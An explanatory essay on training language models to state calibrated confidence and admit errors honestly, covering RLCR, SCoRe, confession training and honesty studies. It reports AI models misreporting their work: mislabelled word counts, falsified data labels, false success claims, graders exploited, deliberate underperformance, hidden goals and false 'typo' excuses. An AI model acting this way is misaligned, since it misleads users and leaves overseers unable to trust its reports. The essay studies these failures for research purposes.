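Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. They separately trained the same base model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

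| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On familiar tasks, RLCR nearly eliminated or greatly reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On new tasks it roughly halved the error, but still left a large gap between confidence and accuracy, of 21 or 25 points. The ranking of answers by confidence improved less. After training on HotpotQA, the AUROC on the other datasets was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the correctness reward, so the model would still often give a wrong answer more confidence than a right one.

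A model can also place too much total confidence in conflicting answers. A proper Sudoku has one solution, so a model's confidence in all the different grids it might give shouldn't add up to more than 100 per cent. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the total for the model trained with RLCR was close to 100 per cent on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks it exceeded 100 per cent, but by less than the total for the model trained with the correctness reward.

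Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without any analysis. A second model trained just to judge the first one's answers also did well, with an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. A developer willing to run two models can therefore get much of the benefit without retraining the one that answers.

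RLCR also produced better calibration than the correctness reward in other models, though the size of the improvement varied. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B, the calibration error was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

Wu and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that its calibration error on the factual questions of SimpleQA was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of the questions correctly. On hard mathematics problems, abstaining improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale for their model and by 0.207 for GPT-5. The small model's confidence was therefore a better guide to which of its own answers to withhold, though this doesn't mean that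 it made fewer errors than GPT-5.

He and colleagues compared RLCR with their threshold method, using the scaled-down scoring rule averaged over ten thresholds. RLCR scored higher in the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214), and the threshold method scored higher in the 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 to 0.236). Both beat ordinary training, which scored 0.167 in the smaller model and 0.195 in the larger. The threshold method responded to steps as small as one percentage point, while the RLCR model stated its confidence only in tenths. The differences in score are small and inconsistent, and the researchers were testing their own method, so the results don't settle which is better.

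Researchers at ByteDance, Meta and Google contributed to these studies, but they trained only open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments show what the rewards can do, not how companies train their commercial chatbots.

Like the abstention penalty, RLCR scores the first answer and not the excuse, but it could still make the excuse less convincing. A model that had put its chance of being right at 40 per cent could hardly claim later that it had solved the puzzle and merely mistyped the result. A confidence figure on the second grid would also help, because the user could rely on it instead of the typo excuse. However, a conversation that contains a rejected grid is unlike the single questions used in training, and calibration was much weaker on unfamiliar tasks.

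One of the RLCR experiments also produced something close to a genuine typo. Before the reinforcement learning on mathematics, the researchers trained one version of the model to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. On questions outside mathematics, this version often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number in the answer field. By the tests in the first section, that is a copying error. But when the researchers told the model in the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers there, its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent. The errors came largely from a habit the model had picked up in training. Calling one of them a typo would have been roughly right, but a user who took this to mean a one-off slip would have been wrong to trust the next answer.

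### Reporting internal uncertainty

A model's stated confidence can match its internal uncertainty without matching the truth. The hypothetical model described earlier reached the same wrong grid in four attempts out of ten but claimed to be 95 per cent sure of it. If it said 40 per cent instead, its statement would be faithful to its own behaviour. A model that made the same mistake every time could faithfully say 100 per cent and always be wrong. A model can also be calibrated without reporting its internal uncertainty. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and says "70 per cent" after every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish answers it always gives from answers it gives once in five attempts.

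In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) at Yale University and Google trained models to express their uncertainty faithfully. They estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence by checking how consistently its other attempts agree with that sentence, which measures the model's behaviour rather than its activations.

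During training, the model attaches a confidence to every sentence it writes. The main reward is for matching the internal confidence, with smaller parts of the reward protecting accuracy, calibration to the truth and the format. The model then has to predict how faithful its own figures are. Suppose three of the four figures in a response are close enough to the internal confidence, so that its faithfulness is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.95, the quality of its self-assessment is

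Z = 1 − (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.96

If the model predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75. When a response is more faithful than the group's average, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Accurate self-assessment therefore strengthens the training signal from a good response, but it can't make an unfaithful response count as good.

The researchers trained the models on 2,000 factual questions, half with the model's highest ratings of its own faithfulness and half with its lowest. They then tested the models on ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. In the table, a faithfulness of 1 is perfect. The Brier score measures how far internal confidence is from the truth, so lower is better.

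| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full method | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, without self-assessment | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, full method | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
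| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Both small models ended up more faithful than GPT-5, though they had less knowledge. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they were trained to express doubt faithfully, while GPT-5 and Gemini were only prompted to do so. The researchers also measured faithfulness with their own refinement of an existing score. The result shows that faithful reporting doesn't require a large model, but GPT-5 might do just as well with the same training.

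Llama's results show that faithfulness can improve while calibration gets worse. The self-assessment step raised its faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 but worsened its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26, slightly worse than it would get by giving every answer 50 per cent confidence. Llama had become good at reporting its internal confidence, but that confidence poorly predicted whether its answers were right. Both measures improved for Qwen.

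Users usually see words instead of numbers, so Liu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite the responses with phrases that fit the confidence scores. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The doubt in the final text reflects the first model's scores, even though a different model chose the words.

For a Sudoku, this training could make the model's first answer carry a warning instead of sounding sure whenever its attempts disagree. It wouldn't help with a method that fails the same way each time, and it could make the typo excuse worse. If a developer applied this training to explanations, the model's internal confidence in "typo" would be the share of its attempted explanations that gave that cause. A model that gives "typo" as the cause every time, whatever went wrong, would then earn the full faithfulness reward for expressing certainty.

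## Which training gets models to admit mistakes accurately?

When a user complains about a wrong Sudoku grid, a model can correct it, admit the error, and explain what caused it. GPT-4 corrected its wrong correlation coefficient and admitted the error, but gave a false cause. Training that improves one of these abilities may leave the others unchanged if the reward doesn't measure them. For example, a grader that compares the second grid with the solution gives no credit for an admission, and one that checks the admission may be unable to check the stated cause.

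### Rewarding a better second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models to correct their own answers. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer a mathematics problem, then told it to correct the error in its solution, "if any", using the same instruction whether the solution was right or wrong. Before training, Gemini's second attempts were less accurate than its first, because it changed more than three right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it fixed.

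The obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate good corrections. The researchers tried this with Gemini's own successful revisions and with wrong answers paired with right ones. The table compares these methods with the researchers' own, SCoRe.

| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
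| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

All figures are shares of the full set of problems. Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the examples contained the old model's errors, and training changes which errors a model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its new ones. Second, imitation taught the model that leaving an answer alone is usually safe. In the fourth row, it never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

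Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer had the same problem. On the training questions, a model can earn full marks either by improving on its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and the model learned to repeat its first answer.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second answer but penalises any change in how the model writes its first one. The first answers stay as flawed as before, so the model can gain only by revising them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

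total reward = r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α at 2, fixing a wrong answer scores 3 points, giving the right answer twice scores 2, failing twice scores 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −1. As written, the formula would reward a model for getting its first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy rose by more than seven points. Another term in the reward, which penalises drifting too far from the original model, may have helped prevent it.

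The second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. About six in seven wrong first answers were still wrong after the second attempt. On programming problems, which the researchers tested with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the gain from a second attempt rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, mostly because the model fixed more wrong answers. In mathematics, removing the first stage of training reduced the gain from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6.

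SCoRe doesn't reward models for admitting mistakes. In one published example, the model was asked for the remainder when 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 is divided by 7, and it first answered 1. Its second solution replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying and reached the right answer, 3, without mentioning the earlier mistake. A model trained only in this way could earn the same reward for correcting a Sudoku grid whether it called the old grid a typo or said nothing about it.

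Since 2024, developers have moved much of this correction into the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before they reply. This fits the results of Self-Correction Bench, where reasoning models had little or no blind spot for errors planted in their own replies. If models catch more of their slips before answering, the wrong grids that still reach users are more likely to contain errors the model couldn't detect, or to be miscopied at the last step. Better self-correction could therefore make faulty methods a more common cause of the remaining errors, while models keep giving the same excuses for them.

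### Confessions with their own reward

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write "confessions", and they trained these separately from its answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains the procedure. The model first answers a prompt, and training scores the answer as usual for correctness, style, safety and other qualities. A system message then prompts the model to list every instruction and constraint the answer should have satisfied, judge whether it satisfied each one, and report any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

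A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives an additional reward for admitting it. The reward model doesn't need an answer key, so OpenAI could in principle use the method on tasks where nobody has recorded whether the model complied.

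In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. GPT-5 Thinking noted in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as failed and pointed out that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words. The published paraphrase describes a failed attempt without mentioning the decision to approximate, so the admission is accurate but leaves out part of the cause.

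The researchers tested the model on tasks unlike its training data that they had designed to provoke cheating, scheming, hallucination and disobedience. On average, in 4.4 per cent of cases the model failed to comply and then didn't confess. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of failures that went unconfessed must be higher. According to a news summary by DeepLearning.AI, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, there were 12 evaluations, and in 11 of them the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. The summary also gives combined results for the five hallucination tests:

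| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to only 95.3 per cent, so anything calculated from them is approximate. The model failed to confess about 7 per cent of its hallucinations, and it falsely confessed to hallucinating in about a fifth of its sound answers. Roughly 78 per cent of its confessions were justified, but that share depends on how often it hallucinated, which was more than 40 per cent of the time on these deliberately difficult tests. If it hallucinated in 5 per cent of ordinary answers, with the same rates of missed and false confessions, only about 19 per cent of its confessions would be justified. A developer could still use these confessions to decide which answers to check, but a user who treated each one as proof of an error would usually be wrong.

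In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure.

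A model cannot confess an error it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A wrong Sudoku grid usually belongs in this category, since the model presents it as a solution and may not have noticed the repeated digits.

The format of the confession might help the model find an error that it missed while solving a Sudoku. The model has to list the puzzle's constraints, including the column rule, and go through the columns to judge whether the grid satisfies it. An admission would also be better evidence that the model recognized the error than an apology to a user who has already complained, because the request for a confession doesn't reveal whether the grid is wrong. OpenAI hasn't published such a test on Sudokus.

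The user might never see the confession, however, because it is a second output that the model writes only when a system message asks for one. The reward for the confession doesn't apply to the ordinary conversation, and OpenAI describes the method as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. The same model could tell a user that a wrong grid was a typo and then correctly report in its confession that the grid broke the column rule.

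### Does the training produce truer admissions or better apologies?

A model can fool a judge that scores confessions, just as it can fool one that scores answers. Training might therefore teach a model to write confessions that sound candid, like those in which DeepSeek V4 routinely accused itself of stereotyping. A model could also admit to the smallest fault the judge would believe. "I made a typo" is an admission of this kind, because it concedes the error but implies that the method was sound.

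Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If a false confession would also trick its judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This is likely because the model can show how it cheated. Checking a specific admission is also easier than searching a whole answer for unknown faults.

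An experiment supports this reply. The researchers used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions on tasks like the word-count letter. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this in its answers, so the judge detected fewer and fewer violations. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed almost every time it failed to comply. If confession training mainly taught a model to please its judge, the confessions would probably have drifted from the truth as the answers did.

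The experiment concerns whether the model broke a rule, and both advantages of honesty may disappear when the claim is about the cause of an error. A model that cheated deliberately can often describe what it did from its own chain of thought, but a model that ignored the column rule may have no record of it. The judge can count words or look for repeated digits, but it can't check whether a slip occurred in the model's computation. Suppose it accepts "typo" 80 per cent of the time, whatever happened, and accepts "my method ignored the columns" 60 per cent of the time when that is true. "Typo" would then earn more reward on average, so more training would strengthen the excuse.

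In one evaluation, Barak and colleagues told the model that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its confessions on this evaluation seemed to get worse with training. When the researchers read them, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit.

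Barak and colleagues also tested whether a confession helps a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of misbehaviour, detect that a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. Confessions helped in some cases, but in many, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought. They point out that confessions suited this task poorly because they report wrongdoing, not influences. The typo excuse, however, is a claim about what influenced the answer.

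### Training on unrelated lies

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Claude models more honest in general. The researchers built five test situations in which a model often states things it has reason to know are false. Two put an ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 under pressure to lie, either by giving it a role that called for lying or by having it answer multiple-choice questions from a user who seemed to intend harm. The other three used models trained to lie or conceal something. One solved mathematics problems properly only when the prompt contained a password, one followed encrypted instructions and denied it, and one pursued a hidden goal.

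The best training method used about 10,000 invented system prompts that told a model to deceive its users, together with honest replies. In one example, the prompt tells an assistant for car owners to play down safety problems, and the assistant reassures a driver whose brakes are grinding. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the assistant admits that it was not. None of the examples came from the five test situations.

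On average, the models gave honest responses 27 per cent of the time before this training and 52 per cent after it. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised the figure to 65 per cent. Further training on computer code or ordinary web text did much less, so the improvement didn't come simply from the models forgetting how to lie. Honesty training and the prompt together reached about 80 per cent or more in three of the situations. The combination helped least with the model that had a hidden goal, where training alone reached 36 per cent and prompting alone 10 per cent.

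Training models to admit mistakes can also make them more honest in other ways. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to reveal hidden objectives. The paper's own method keeps the honest behaviour in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its normal answers, so that the honesty training can't make those answers worse. Wang and colleagues also tried training a separate honest persona, but without such an add-on, and found that it did no better than training the ordinary assistant. The two personas influenced each other, and the honest one still sometimes lied.

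These methods bring out knowledge that a model already has. In the car example, the model can read the reason for its dishonest advice in the system prompt. After a wrong Sudoku, the conversation may not contain the cause of the error. A model trained on examples like the car one might become more willing to admit that it has no idea what went wrong, or it might learn to respond to accusations with detailed confessions.

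One of Wang and colleagues' checks shows that a model can easily admit to mistakes it hasn't made. When they let the model that needed a password continue the conversation after its solution, it said it had made a mistake in 77 per cent of its wrong solutions but also in 40 per cent of its right ones. If half the solutions were wrong, only about two-thirds of those admissions would be correct. They ran the check before any honesty training and meant it to show that the model could recognise its errors.

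### What developers ask for and measure

OpenAI trains its models on a large and varied set of examples of how its published guidelines, the Model Spec, apply in real situations. One stated aim of its confession research is for models to "truthfully report on their actions". Anthropic also publishes guidelines for Claude, which it calls a constitution. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, part of a third-party digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the kinds of honesty Anthropic assesses under the constitution include asserting only what the model believes to be true, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions through framing.

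An unsupported typo claim conflicts with at least the last two principles, because it presents a guess as fact and gives the impression that the model had solved the puzzle. A reply that followed these principles might point to an error the user can check and admit that the cause is unknown: "The third and fourth columns contain repeated digits, so the grid is wrong. I don't know what caused this."

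The system cards that developers publish with new models mostly measure false claims made before anyone complains. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, then counted final messages with misleading statements, such as false claims to have completed an action, verified a result or used a tool. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was about four times Astra's. In a simpler test, the models had to answer questions that called for a web search while the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra.

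OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions that normally discourage deception in its products. It also picked tasks that would bring out the behaviour, so the tests are better evidence of improvement between models than of how often users encounter false claims. For a more realistic comparison, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had another model flag bad behaviour. Low-severity flags, which cover behaviour such as overstating success, fell from 19.46 per cent of tasks with Sol to 13.62 per cent with Astra. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that declined.

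Apollo Research, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, came closer to testing how models respond when challenged. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. A model can therefore make fewer false claims than its predecessor and still defend the ones it makes. At maximum effort, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples. Apollo warned against treating the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

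Anthropic's findings are also mixed. *Section 4a*, from the same digest, reports that Mythos Preview made far fewer misleading claims about its own actions. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often.

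These models are recent but no longer the newest. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. A lower rate of false reports benefits users, especially those who rely on coding agents, but it doesn't show whether a model that admits an error can correctly explain what caused it.

### Planting the cause of an error

To score a model's explanations of its errors, a researcher needs to know what caused the errors. Reading the model's chain of thought reveals some causes, but this is becoming less reliable, since OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. A researcher can instead cause errors deliberately, and could do so in several ways with the small Sudoku.

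| Cause | How to produce it | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Record the token probabilities and select grids in which the program drew a digit the model considered unlikely | A slip in writing the grid |
| Miscopying | Place the right grid in the chain of thought and force one wrong digit into the answer | A slip in writing the grid |
| Missing rule | Train a copy of the model on grids that break the column rule | A faulty method |
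| Wrong clue | Have an image-reading tool misreport one digit of the puzzle | Wrong information from the tool |

The unlucky draws are the most natural of these, because the error occurs by chance and the researcher only has to record it. In each case, the researcher would tell the model that its grid is wrong, ask why, and compare the explanation with the known cause.

The test needs a balanced mix of slips and faulty methods. If 90 per cent of the errors were slips, a model that always said "typo" would score 90 per cent. With 100 of each, it would score 50 per cent. A model that said "typo" after 90 of those slips and 70 of the faulty methods would have some sensitivity to the cause, but only 90 of its 160 typo claims, or 56 per cent, would be true. The test should also include correct grids that the user wrongly rejects, to count false admissions, and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

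A harder version would remove the clues in the text. A researcher could collect the same one-swap grid from the normal model, where it is a slip, and from the copy trained without the column rule. The two conversations would look identical, so another model reading them could only guess at the cause of each error. If the two models still explained their own errors correctly, they would have to be using information that isn't in the text.

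Parts of this test already exist. Self-Correction Bench planted errors but scored only whether models corrected them, and Lindsey forced Claude to say random words and asked whether it had meant to. Wang and colleagues' model also had a planted cause, a hidden goal. Training had taught it to exploit supposed biases in how its answers were scored, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to give false explanations when it added chocolate where it didn't belong. After honesty training and with an honesty prompt, the model sometimes listed adding chocolate among its biases. But the judge checked only whether the model had revealed that it was seeking reward, so a confession with some false details could still have counted as honest.

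In *Sample binary causal claims*, researchers test a proposed cause by changing it. Each item claims that something caused a model's behaviour, and the claim is labelled "true" if the change made the behaviour more or less frequent. In one item, a model made an error that looks a lot like a typo, writing `related_reviews` in a program where the correct name was `relatedReviews`. If a model blamed a wrong Sudoku on the way the clues were laid out, researchers could change the layout and see whether the error rate fell. This method works for causes that operate repeatedly, but it can't confirm that one particular wrong digit was a slip.

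Planted errors could also serve as training data, because their known causes would let calibration rewards score a model's explanations. The model might learn to recognise the signs of a planted error without learning anything about its natural ones, so researchers would have to keep some types of cause out of the training and test on those. With the column-blind copy, the training that removes the rule may also change how the model talks about its mistakes.

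Barak and colleagues want to find out whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about answers written by a different model, but they haven't yet published the comparison. A model confessing about its own answer has access to the activations from that answer, which might let it report more than a reader of the transcript could.
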